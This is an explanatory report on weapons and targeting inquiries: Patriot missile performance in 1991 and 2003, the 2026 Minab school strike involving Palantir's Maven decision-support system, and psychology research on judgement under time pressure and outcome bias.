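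The Army's other main document was a spreadsheet that an officer filled in from telephone calls to units. In several entries, crews claimed to have destroyed more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The officer told GAO that he had kept it only to follow events, not to analyze performance.

The evidence also had no good baseline. Some Scuds broke up and failed to explode properly even though no Patriot had fired at them. If one had, the Army would have counted the dud as evidence of a hit.

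Staff from the Patriot programme office and related Army offices did the scoring, with help from the manufacturer, Raytheon (now RTX). By April 1992 the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for this analysis. Raytheon's engineers knew the system better than anyone, but the company and the programme office both had a stake in a high score. Sullivan and colleagues, who had served on a panel convened by the American Physical Society, thought it was a mistake to have only those two parties study a new weapon.

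The Army revised its analysis just before the April hearing. Major General Jay Garner told the committee that the Army knew the Patriot had succeeded operationally but had no scientific proof, and that it had collected what data it could in a war.

### Measuring misses from the evening news

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), first examined damage reports in the Israeli press and found that Scuds had done more damage in Israel after the Patriots arrived than before. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was hard to reconcile with a 96% success rate. He and his MIT colleague George Lewis then examined film that television crews had shot from hotel rooftops. The Army had not used this film to score engagements.

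Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, analysed 33 interceptor shots at 18 Scuds. A Scud at interception height falls at about two kilometres a second, so it moves about 70 metres between frames of television video recorded at 30 frames a second. The gas from an exploding interceptor stops within a few thousandths of a second, so the fireball stays almost still in the video and gives a fixed point to measure from.

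For each shot, Lewis and Postol measured the on-screen distance from the centre of the fireball to the Scud in the first frame that showed the fireball, then divided it by the distance the Scud moved between frames. Over Riyadh on 26 January, the ratio was nine. If the fireball was close to the Scud's path, the interceptor had exploded about 630 metres away, and its pellets had little chance of working beyond 5 to 10 metres. Lewis and Postol counted a shot as a clear miss only if the ratio was at least about three. The average was about ten.

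The method cannot measure a near miss, but it can still be used to judge whether a shot failed. In a later count of 32 shots, 24 were clear misses, and in the other eight the fireball covered the Scud. Lewis and Postol judged those eight by what came out of the fireball and whether a flash followed on the ground, which they took to be the warhead exploding. After adding less complete film of other Scuds, they eventually scored 29 engagements and found no destroyed warheads. They counted 28 as failures and left one open because the Scud may have landed outside the area the battery was defending.

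The Army's 59% success rate implies 18 failures in the whole war. Sullivan and colleagues pointed out that 28 failures on film would contradict this even if every unfilmed engagement had succeeded. They had checked the method in detail but had not measured the film themselves.

### The Army's and Raytheon's replies

The Army and Raytheon said news film could not show whether a Scud had been hit. An Army test range that studied the film for the Army reached the same conclusion, though it had worked almost entirely from edited broadcasts. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist then at a Washington think tank, told the House committee that a slow camera makes a good shot look late, because the Scud flies past the explosion before the next frame. This does happen, but it can explain a gap of only up to one frame's travel, about 70 metres, and some gaps were nine times that.

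GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) also disputed the film evidence. The experts GAO consulted objected that the cameras were too slow, that one camera can't show depth and that broadcasters might have spliced together different engagements. GAO did no technical review of the videos, so its letter is a survey of expert opinion. The most serious objection is the possible editing, but Lewis and Postol had used uncut film where they could get it.

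A better reply, *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman, 1999), sorted the 29 scored engagements by the best evidence for each. Stein and Kantelis were Raytheon engineers.

| Best evidence of failure | Engagements |
|---|---|
| Heavy damage on the ground | 8 |
| Every shot on film was a clear miss | 4 |
| A fast object left the fireball apparently unchanged | 3 |
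| A flash on the ground | 12 |
| Other | 2 |

They accepted the eight cases with heavy damage and disputed most of the others. A heavy object that hits the ground fast enough can produce a flash without any explosive, and by the panel's figures, the impact of an intact Scud releases about twice as much energy as its warhead. They also argued that the panel misunderstood the Army's count of four duds. The Army had counted only the warheads it recovered nearly whole, and small craters suggested that others had failed to explode fully. In two of the four "clear miss" cases, they wrote, searchers had found Scud debris with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it.

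Their article had not gone through full peer review, and its authors included the manufacturer's staff, but it does identify the weak point. The eight cases with heavy damage are consistent with the Army's count of 18 failures. If the flashes also count as explosions, Sullivan and colleagues have 19 failures based on ground damage or flashes, which contradicts the Army's count. The difference is only one failure, but that assumes Patriot succeeded in all of the other 25 engagements, which nobody claimed.

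The recovered fragments are a problem for the film analysis, because a shot that missed by hundreds of metres could not have left them. Stein and colleagues suggested that the interceptor and the Scud may have crossed at an angle that the simple geometry did not account for. Comparing the film with the Army's score for each Scud could have tested this, but the scores were still classified in 1999, when the panel members asked the Army to release them. Lewis and Postol (2000) answered the critics again.

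The wartime claims were clearly wrong, and the Army's own evidence doesn't support the 59% figure. The Israeli studies, GAO's audit, Hildreth's review and the film all suggest that Patriots destroyed few warheads, but none of them gives an exact number.

### A tenth of a second at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97, and no Patriot fired at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. Investigators could explain this failure with far more confidence than the others, because the cause was in the software and they could reproduce it.

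When the Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time to predict where it should appear next. The radar then processes signals only from a small window, called the range gate, around that point. The computer confirms the object as a Scud if it appears in the range gate and drops it otherwise.

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second, and the software multiplied that count by one tenth to get seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer had only 24 bits to store it. If one bit held the sign and the other 23 held binary places, the stored value was too small by about 0.000000095. The calculated time therefore fell behind by that many seconds for every tenth of a second the computer had been running.

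After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second, each with an error of about 0.0000000954 seconds, for a total error of 0.3433 seconds. GAO reports the same figure, and the same calculation reproduces the other errors in its table.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Window shift in GAO's table | Shift at 3,750 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 m | 6 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 m | 46 m |
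| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 m | 115 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 m | 576 m |

The distances in GAO's table agree less well with its text, which puts the Scud's speed at about 3,750 miles an hour, or 1,676 metres a second. The table's shifts require 2,000 metres a second, the speed Lewis and Postol used for a Scud at interception height. The conclusion is the same at either speed. Army officials said that the Patriot could not track a Scud once the window had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours. On the same scale, the shift after 100 hours was 250%.

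The clock error might have done no harm if it had been the same throughout the program. The prediction depends on the time between two radar readings, so equal errors in both times would almost cancel. Robert Skeel, a computer scientist, explained in 1992 that programmers had put a more accurate time conversion into only some parts of the code, so the errors no longer cancelled.

The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the Scud hit Dhahran. On 11 February the Patriot project office in Alabama received Israeli recordings that showed a 20% shift after eight hours. Officials could have found the 20-hour limit by multiplying both figures by two and a half, but they did not, because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned units about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours. Restarting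 the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock, but the battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived.

GAO reports that the new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day too late, because wartime transport was difficult to arrange. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), the tape was in Saudi Arabia by 24 February. Both accounts can be true if the tape spent those two days travelling within the country. Installing the software would have meant shutting the battery down for one to two hours.

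GAO's staff examined the program's instructions and repeated the key calculations, so their explanation of why the battery did not fire doesn't depend on anyone's memory of that night. It doesn't show that an interceptor would have destroyed the warhead, and the record of the other engagements gives little reason to think one would have.

### Nine missiles and two friendly aircraft

When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, the Army had better Patriot radars and a new interceptor, the PAC-3, which destroys a missile by hitting it. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Data from other sensors confirmed eight of the kills and indicated that the ninth was probable, much better evidence than the Army had in 1991. Nine successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 28%.

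The Army claimed a perfect record for the Patriot in 2003. In *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, called that claim "at best, a wild twisting of the facts", noting that an Army report documented 23 Iraqi launches. The Army's claim holds for the missiles that Patriots engaged, and a battery has no reason to fire at one that threatens nothing. Samson's stronger criticism, set out in *Patriots* (2003), is that the Patriots faced slower missiles than the Scud and that low-flying cruise missiles got past them. Defense One (2023) quoted Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher, who doubted that a Patriot had ever intercepted a long-range ballistic missile in combat.

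Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft. Early on 23 March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The battery's crew believed it was heading towards them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile.

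Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt.

By later American accounts, commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping launchers on standby, so that no battery could fire until someone made them ready. This precaution depended on everyone knowing whether a battery's computer was set to fire automatically. On 2 April a battery received an order to make its launchers ready while its computer was still on that setting, and it fired.

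### Two inquiries into the same weapon

A Royal Air Force board of inquiry investigated the loss of the Tornado, and the Ministry of Defence published the board's findings in May 2004. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance throughout the campaign and released a summary in January 2005.

| | British board of inquiry | Defense Science Board |
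|---|---|---|
| Classification | The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad. They covered weapons from all over the world instead of those Iraq had. | The software and operating rules suited a heavy missile attack, and the Iraqi attack was light. |
| Automatic operation | The crew fired, but its doctrine was to engage early and trust the system. | The system ran largely automatically, and operators needed more control. |
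| Crew training | It covered generic threats and neglected false alarms. | It taught operators to trust the software. |
| Identification signals | The Tornado did not answer, and the battery lacked one set of codes. | The main identification system worked poorly in general. |
| Knowledge of the airspace | The battery had arrived before its communications equipment. | Units did not share tracking data well enough. |

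Aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio query from friendly forces. The British board thought the Tornado's equipment had probably lost power. The Patriot battery could have tried a second, simpler code, but nobody had loaded it. The board treated these as faults in one aircraft and one battery. The American panel saw a weakness that the services had known about for years, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. If friendly aircraft often fail to answer, a missing reply is poor evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

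The panel also noted that few of the objects in the sky were hostile. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the computer had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 5,000, it would have produced about eight false missiles, nearly as many as the real ones. A crew that had learned to trust the screen would then have been wrong almost half the time it showed a missile. The two shootdowns amount to about one in 20,000 sorties, a rate that a peacetime test of a few hundred flights would probably not have revealed.

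The British board could examine the Tornado's records and question the people who maintained and directed it. It also obtained an account of what the Patriot crew saw, but it had no power to compel American soldiers to give evidence or to change an American weapon. The Defense Science Board could study classified data on every engagement, but its short public summary does not reconstruct either shootdown. Readers can follow the British board's reasoning from the Tornado shootdown to its causes, but they have to take the American panel's broader conclusions largely on trust.

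The two groups worked separately, and both criticised the training that taught crews to trust the system, which makes that finding more credible. They disagree less about the computer's role than the table might suggest. A person launched the interceptor at the Tornado, but the computer had classified the aircraft, and the crew had little other information.

No public list appears to match the recommendations of either group with what the two governments did about them, but some changes are visible. PDB-6, a later release of the Army's Patriot software, was meant to distinguish better between aircraft and different kinds of missile. American and NATO forces replaced the old coded identification signal with a newer one, but finished only around 2020.

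Training seems to have changed least. In 2015 DOT&E reported that Patriot training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements, and that two earlier tests, including the one for PDB-6, had shown the same thing.

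## The inquiry into the Minab school strike

The staff who planned the first American strikes on Iran in 2026 approved an attack on a primary school that a military database still listed as an Iranian naval facility. They had days to question that listing, whereas Patriot crews in 2003 had about a minute to question the computer's label for an aircraft. The planners used the Maven Smart System, an AI decision-support system made by the American software company Palantir, so investigators had to ask what the software contributed. The investigators had done most of their work by the summer, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published any of it by early December 2026.

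### The strike and the count of the dead

The war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli attacks across Iran. In Minab, a city of about 76,000 people near the Strait of Hormuz, staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and asked parents by phone to fetch their children early. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press (AP) report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes a father who collected his son, set off for the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later. An earlier report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the strike at about 10:45 a.m.

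Officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, according to Hindustan Times. The AP found from satellite images that munitions had struck at least five buildings in the surrounding compound, but it could not establish how many hit the school.

Counts of the dead differ. A Minab resident told the AP that doctors at the local hospital estimated at least 108 bodies by the end of the first day. Iranian state media soon reported 168. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) gives a figure from Iranian officials of more than 175. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, spent months matching names in open sources and identified 157 of the dead: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, 26 of whom worked at the school. It puts the total between 157 and 168. Fox 4's *Hegseth impeachment vote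 looms in the House* gives a figure of more than 200, which matches none of these counts.

The Airwars range is the best guide because its lower end consists of named people. But nobody could check it on the ground, because Iran kept out most foreign journalists and shut down the internet, and families feared punishment if they talked.

### Who has said what

US Central Command (Centcom), headed by Admiral Brad Cooper, carried out the strike and ordered the inquiry. Cooper, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth have said little on the record, so almost everything known about the cause comes from unnamed officials who talked to reporters.

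| Question | American officials on the record | Unnamed officials, through reporters | Outside investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hit the school? | Trump: "I don't think it was us" | American forces | American forces |
| What was the building? | Cooper: a school on an active cruise missile base | A school that a database listed as military | A school, fenced off from the base years earlier |
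| Why did it become a target? | No answer while the inquiry continues | Old data, haste, too much trust in software | The United States did not do everything feasible to verify it |
| What part did AI play? | No specific answer | Accounts differ | Not established |

Cooper's description of the site is partly fair, since the school stood beside a working base and other buildings there may have been lawful targets. But a wall separated the school from the base, and they had separate entrances.

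The unnamed officials quoted by several news organisations agree on the main points, which makes those points more credible. But some of the officials may be repeating the same internal findings, and readers can't tell how many had seen the evidence themselves.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had labelled the building a military target. Just Security reports that the label dated from when the site was part of a naval base belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that the school was physically separate by 2016. The Free Press Journal, summarising a Bloomberg investigation published in September, dates the walls and entrances to about 2017. Images from 2018 showed brightly painted buildings and a football field. The school also had its own website.

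The main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, says its automated replacement is years late. In 2020, GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the Minab site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the target database, so the note never reached the people choosing targets. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. A US official told the AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school.

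The New York Times reported that targeting staff had relied on satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But images of that age would date from about early 2019, when the walls, the painted buildings and the football field were already there. Either the images were older than reported, or they showed a school that nobody recognised. Newer images would have solved the first problem but not necessarily the second, because staff who believed they were looking at a naval facility might still have missed the signs of a school.

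American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to The New Indian Express, diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the attack, leaving staff a matter of days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets. Laurie Blank, a special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office from 2022 to 2024, told Bloomberg that rushing is harder to justify for targets planned in advance, particularly when the United States chose to start the operation.

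The Minab site passed through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and the targeteers who match weapons to targets. Investigators found that confidence in the site's military label stayed high throughout. If five reviewers each have an 80% chance of spotting a wrong entry and check independently, all five will miss it only about once in 3,000 cases. If all five look only at the same database entry, the chance that they all miss the error stays close to the first reviewer's 20%.

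American military doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

Unnamed officials told CNN that senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on Iranian targets for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. If true, this is more serious than a misplaced note, because the commanders knew that the data might be wrong. The inquiry's report should show whether any such warning covered Minab.

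### The missing civilian-harm review

The Pentagon also had specialists whose job was to work out who might be living or working near a target. Hegseth cut these teams by about 90%, officials told Bloomberg, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. The rules did not require such a review, but officials said it would have been another chance to notice the school.

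The cuts also affected the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had ordered the Pentagon to create in 2022. Wes Bryant, who joined it in 2024 and led its work on assessing civilian harm, told the AP that the cuts stopped the office from updating "no-strike lists", which record protected places such as schools and hospitals, and that people there already knew the list was out of date.

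Bryant's last point weakens the case that the cuts caused the strike. The wrong entry had been there for years before Hegseth took charge, including a period when the office had its full staff. Even Centcom's original ten specialists would have had more than 100 targets each on the first day's list. A reviewer who chose to check the Minab compound would still have had a good chance of catching the error, because the evidence was easy to find. Reporters found the school in Iranian business listings.

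### What part Maven played

Maven combines more than 150 data sources, including satellite images and intelligence reports, in one program. Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, and the program can suggest targets, rank them and recommend weapons. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarise documents inside it. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets in the campaign and help choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

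Early critics blamed AI for the strike, but people close to the military soon rejected that claim. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They said the Minab compound would have been a "deliberate target", picked long in advance, whereas the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that software that compared old and new images, or searched the internet, could have prevented the strike.

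Six months later, Bloomberg's sources, who included people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, attributed a larger role to AI. They said that some Centcom staff had placed too much confidence in Maven and expected it to catch old or contradictory intelligence. Maven processed the site with its outdated label and listed it among the recommended targets for the first day.

The two accounts agree more than their headlines suggest, since both trace the error to a database that people had failed to update. They differ on whether staff checked less carefully because they had Maven, which Bloomberg's sources were better placed to know. Albergotti's conclusion that the early speculation about AI "turned out to be wrong" was premature. His article appeared on 18 March, before investigators had submitted their findings, and much of it explains how officials normally choose targets rather than what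 they did at Minab.

No public account shows what Maven displayed about the site. It may have ranked the compound highly or just carried it over from an older list. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but they don't show that Minab was one of them. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes an analysis from outside the inquiry that blamed Maven's use of the outdated label and cleared the language model. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, but those figures date from 2024 and measure image recognition, not whether Maven detects outdated database entries.

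The investigators could answer much of this. They examined databases, satellite images, targeting records, messages and computer logs. With the version of Maven that Centcom used on 28 February, they could load the site's record from that day and see whether the screen showed the age of the entry or conflicting information. The logs might also show how long each reviewer spent on the site. If reviewers spent seconds on Minab and similar targets but much longer on targets they assessed without Maven, that would be good evidence that they relied on it too much. None of this would work if nobody kept the old version, and Palantir has since changed the software.

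### Testing Palantir's statement

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software caused the strike.

Unnamed people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts said that the government remains responsible for the quality of the information it supplies. This supports the first part of the statement. It is weaker support for the claim about identifying deficiencies, because a supplier with no duty to correct the customer's data could still have promised a tool that shows when the data is old. Settling that would take the wording of the contract, including any requirement to display the date of an entry or flag conflicts between sources, which their summary doesn't cover.

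The same people said that users of AI systems sometimes expect more than the contract provides. That expectation is easy to understand at Centcom, because a program that puts 150 sources on one screen looks as if it has already compared them. Evidence of what staff learned in training and what Palantir personnel told them would show whether the company encouraged this belief or warned against it, but that evidence has not become public.

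The analyst's 2019 note was in a system that was not connected to the target database, and nobody has said whether that system fed Maven. If it did, Maven held the correct information when staff approved the wrong target. If it did not, no check inside Maven could have found the note, although recent satellite images might still have exposed the error.

After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that review the intelligence again and "identify factors that would disqualify a target". A source described them to Bloomberg as a way to catch mistakes that human reviewers had missed. American courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of fault, partly because doing so would discourage companies from making repairs. The new tools therefore don't show that Palantir broke its contract, but they do show that the company could build such a check within seven months and that Maven now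 checks for faulty intelligence, whatever the contract covered in February.

The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that platforms of this kind already let planners choose which data to use and can warn them when it is old. On that view, whoever configured the system made a preventable mistake. The argument is about such platforms in general, so it is not evidence of how Centcom's was set up. It is also hard to reconcile with Palantir's later additions, unless the earlier warnings were weaker or staff had switched them off.

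Almost nobody outside the Pentagon and Palantir can check these claims. On 12 March more than 120 Democratic members of the House asked Hegseth whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target, and the Pentagon declined to answer publicly because the inquiry was under way. Palantir's claim that there is "no evidence" against its software is hard to refute for now, because the best evidence either way is in a report the Pentagon is holding. The Pentagon also has reasons to avoid a finding against Maven, since it chose the system and uses it widely.

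The new tools are easier to test than the old ones. Testers could plant outdated records among real ones and count how many staff using Maven catch. The planted records would have to resemble Minab's, with the correcting evidence in a different system, or the test would be too easy.

### From the strike to the first findings

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, officials told Bloomberg. The official who spoke to the AP was more cautious, saying the military knew at once that it had struck the area but needed time to confirm that it had hit a school. In public, Trump suggested that Iran could be to blame.

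Centcom completed the first two stages of a standard damage assessment within a week, and they supported the view that the strike was American. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial internal inquiry had found US forces likely responsible. Three days later Hegseth told *60 Minutes*, "we're still investigating", and added that the United States never targets civilians. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found that an American Tomahawk hit the school, possibly because of old targeting data. The next day, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using such data meant the military had not taken all feasible precautions.

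Cooper's command gave the main inquiry to a general from outside Centcom, whose name is not public. The general, who submitted findings in April, was separate from the people who planned the strike, but the command that carried it out reviewed the findings and controlled access to the evidence. As in other command inquiries, the investigator did not have the power to publish the findings.

An official told CNN that the inquiry continued after April because the causes involved layers of mistakes going back years. This is plausible, since the 2019 note and the old database were both outside Centcom's control, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon has not confirmed that the missiles were American. The Defense Department accepted responsibility less than a month after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

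### The intelligence review that nobody ordered

After a strike of this importance, intelligence analysts, usually from the DIA, almost always carry out a third stage of damage assessment. They review all the available images and intelligence to establish what happened and how the strike affected the wider operation. By early July nobody had ordered this assessment for Minab, according to CNN's sources.

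The sources gave different reasons for the gap. One said the review could not run alongside the independent inquiry. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment undermined Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The assessment angered the administration, and the DIA's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, lost his job. The first reason may have been true for a while, but it explains the gap less well in July, about three months after the inquiry's findings were submitted.

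Centcom also let only a few officers see the interviews with service members involved in the strike. CNN's sources objected that commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have used the information. If an outdated entry put one school on the target list, other buildings could be there for the same reason. An Air Force safety board would quickly pass on such a warning after a crash, but there is no similarly fast inquiry for a strike on the wrong target. Palantir's additions to Maven suggest that some lessons were shared anyway.

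### Held past the election

By 19 June the inquiry was in its final stages, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Five days later Trump said he had not read the report and had seen nothing to make him think an American missile was responsible. Hegseth promised to release it "when the appropriate time is right". On 13 July more than two dozen Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, asked for an unclassified version within a week and a plan to prevent a recurrence. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. The next day Trump told Fox News that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

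At least one Republican joined the demand for answers. Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, told the AP that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report.

A UN-backed fact-finding mission reported to the Human Rights Council at about the time of Bloomberg's investigation. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at the school and in a separate strike that killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd. The mission wrote that the failure to verify the school "went beyond negligence". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the report is not legally binding. The mission did not have to determine Maven's role, because the duty to verify a target applies whichever tools the planners use.

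In October, Bloomberg's sources said that advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the Minab report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* adds that no final decision had been made on when to release it, and that officials said the inquiry had been all but complete for several months. The Pentagon said only that the inquiry was continuing. The claim of a political motive therefore rests on unnamed sources, though the report was not released before the election.

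A week after Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, the House considered eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth, brought by Thomas Massie, a Republican. *What are the impeachment articles facing Pete Hegseth?* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that one article accused him of ignoring laws on minimising civilian casualties and cited Minab. Hegseth denied wrongdoing. *US House blocks bid to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (Prothom Alo) reports that the House voted 211 to 204 to send the articles to a Republican-led committee, which Massie expected to kill them. The vote did not require members to rule on the evidence about the school.

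The Army briefed some bereaved American families that month on the drone strike at Port Shuaiba, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. No such briefing for the families in Minab is publicly known.

Democrats have promised their own investigations of Hegseth's time in office, and from January they will run the committees that can demand documents. Congress may also act through the annual defence policy bill. The House committee's version would give committee members the final Minab report within 30 days of the inquiry's completion, but the Pentagon could delay this by not declaring the inquiry complete. The Senate's draft is meant to force the release of this and other inquiries into civilian harm. Negotiators were still working on a joint text in October.

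## Experiments and interviews on judgement under time pressure

The senators who wrote to the Pentagon about Minab wanted an unclassified report within a week, and the Air Force gives its safety boards about thirty days. Psychologists have studied how deadlines and demanding audiences affect judgement since at least the early 1980s. Their results suggest how a hurried board might make mistakes, but can't show how often boards do, because most of the subjects were students or volunteers who had no wreckage to examine or engineers to consult.

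### Settling on the first explanation

Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, used the term "epistemic freezing" for becoming less aware of rival explanations and of evidence that doesn't fit. They predicted that time pressure would increase freezing and that fear of making a visible mistake would reduce it. They ran three experiments, with 200 high-school students and 144 women training as teachers, and looked for three signs of freezing: giving too much weight to whatever came first (the primacy effect), relying on ethnic stereotypes, and staying too close to an initial number (anchoring).

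*The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, a follow-up from the same research group, reported three more experiments on the primacy effect. One varied time pressure and another varied people's fear of being evaluated. The researchers judged that all three strongly confirmed their predictions and agreed with the 1983 findings.

The group later traced freezing to a need for closure, which Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, defined as a desire for definite knowledge about an issue. Some people have more of this need than others, and circumstances can raise it in anyone. It makes people want an answer soon and then hold on to it. For an accident board, holding on to an early answer is more dangerous than forming one. An investigator who suspects a fuel valve on the second day does little harm if she drops the idea when the logs contradict it.

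Tiredness may affect judgement in a similar way to time pressure. In *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, students who had just sat a long final examination relied more on first impressions than rested students did. The difference disappeared when the experimenters held the students accountable for their judgements. Board members who work long days for a month may have more in common with those tired students than with people making a judgement against a time limit.

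Newer experiments cast doubt on the effect of time pressure itself. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) ran four studies of anchoring with 898 people. They preregistered all four, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint of about double or half the true length. Estimates averaged 1,567 km longer after high hints than after low ones. A two-minute limit roughly halved the time people took, but the gap was 1,629 km with the limit and 1,507 km without it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

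None of the four studies found that less time strengthened anchoring. Only two were good tests, because the other two didn't reliably produce ordinary anchoring.

Other claims about the effects of time pressure have also failed to replicate. According to the Association for Psychological Science, 21 laboratories tested 3,596 people and found no overall effect of time pressure on cooperation. *Does Honesty Require Time?* (2020) reported two preregistered replications in which time pressure did not increase cheating. Cooperating and cheating are different from weighing evidence, so these results don't refute the 1983 experiments, but they show how easily such research can mislead. For example, researchers often exclude people who answer too slowly, and those who remain may differ from the comparison group in other ways.

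The time limits in two of the anchoring studies ranged from four seconds to two minutes, whereas a board with thirty days can reconsider an idea overnight, order a laboratory test and listen to a colleague who disagrees. Its deadline probably does harm mainly because checks are left undone, such as the two-week test of TRW's software that Nichols Research never ran.

### Judging a decision by its result

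Investigators know how events ended, but the people they investigate did not know this at the time. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that knowing the outcome changes how people rate a decision, an error called outcome bias. In the first of their five experiments, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions and gave otherwise identical decisions higher ratings when the patient did well.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated that experiment online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version of the story. In the story, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition can have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Depending on the version, either he or his physician decides to go ahead, and the operation either succeeds or fails. Participants rated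 the decision on a seven-point scale from "inexcusable" to "clearly correct".

People rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after reading that it succeeded than after reading that it failed, which is a large effect. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random person who read about the success would rate the decision higher than a random person who read about the failure 70% to 80% of the time. Even people who said that outcomes should not count showed the bias, with an estimated effect of 0.64 standard deviations and a plausible range of 0.21 to 1.08.

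These volunteers knew the exact risk, so the patient's death gave them no new information about whether the choice was wise. Accident investigators usually don't know how much risk an officer accepted, so the accident is evidence about it. Suppose that before a crash, a board would have thought a jet's new software equally likely to fail on one flight in ten or on one in 1,000. If the software causes a crash on its first flight, the board should be 99% sure that the true rate was one in ten. It can then reasonably think worse of the officer who approved the flight, as long as he could have known about the risk.

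Outcome bias also makes decisions look better when they happen to turn out well, as it probably did with the Nimrod before 2006. Investigators do not always blame people after a bad result. The board that investigated the August 2025 Reaper crash found that everyone had followed the procedures for a newly installed engine. A commander could test those procedures by describing the plan to experienced maintenance officers, without mentioning the crash, and asking whether they would approve it.

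Aiyer and colleagues did not vary how long people had to decide, so their results don't show whether hurry makes outcome bias worse.

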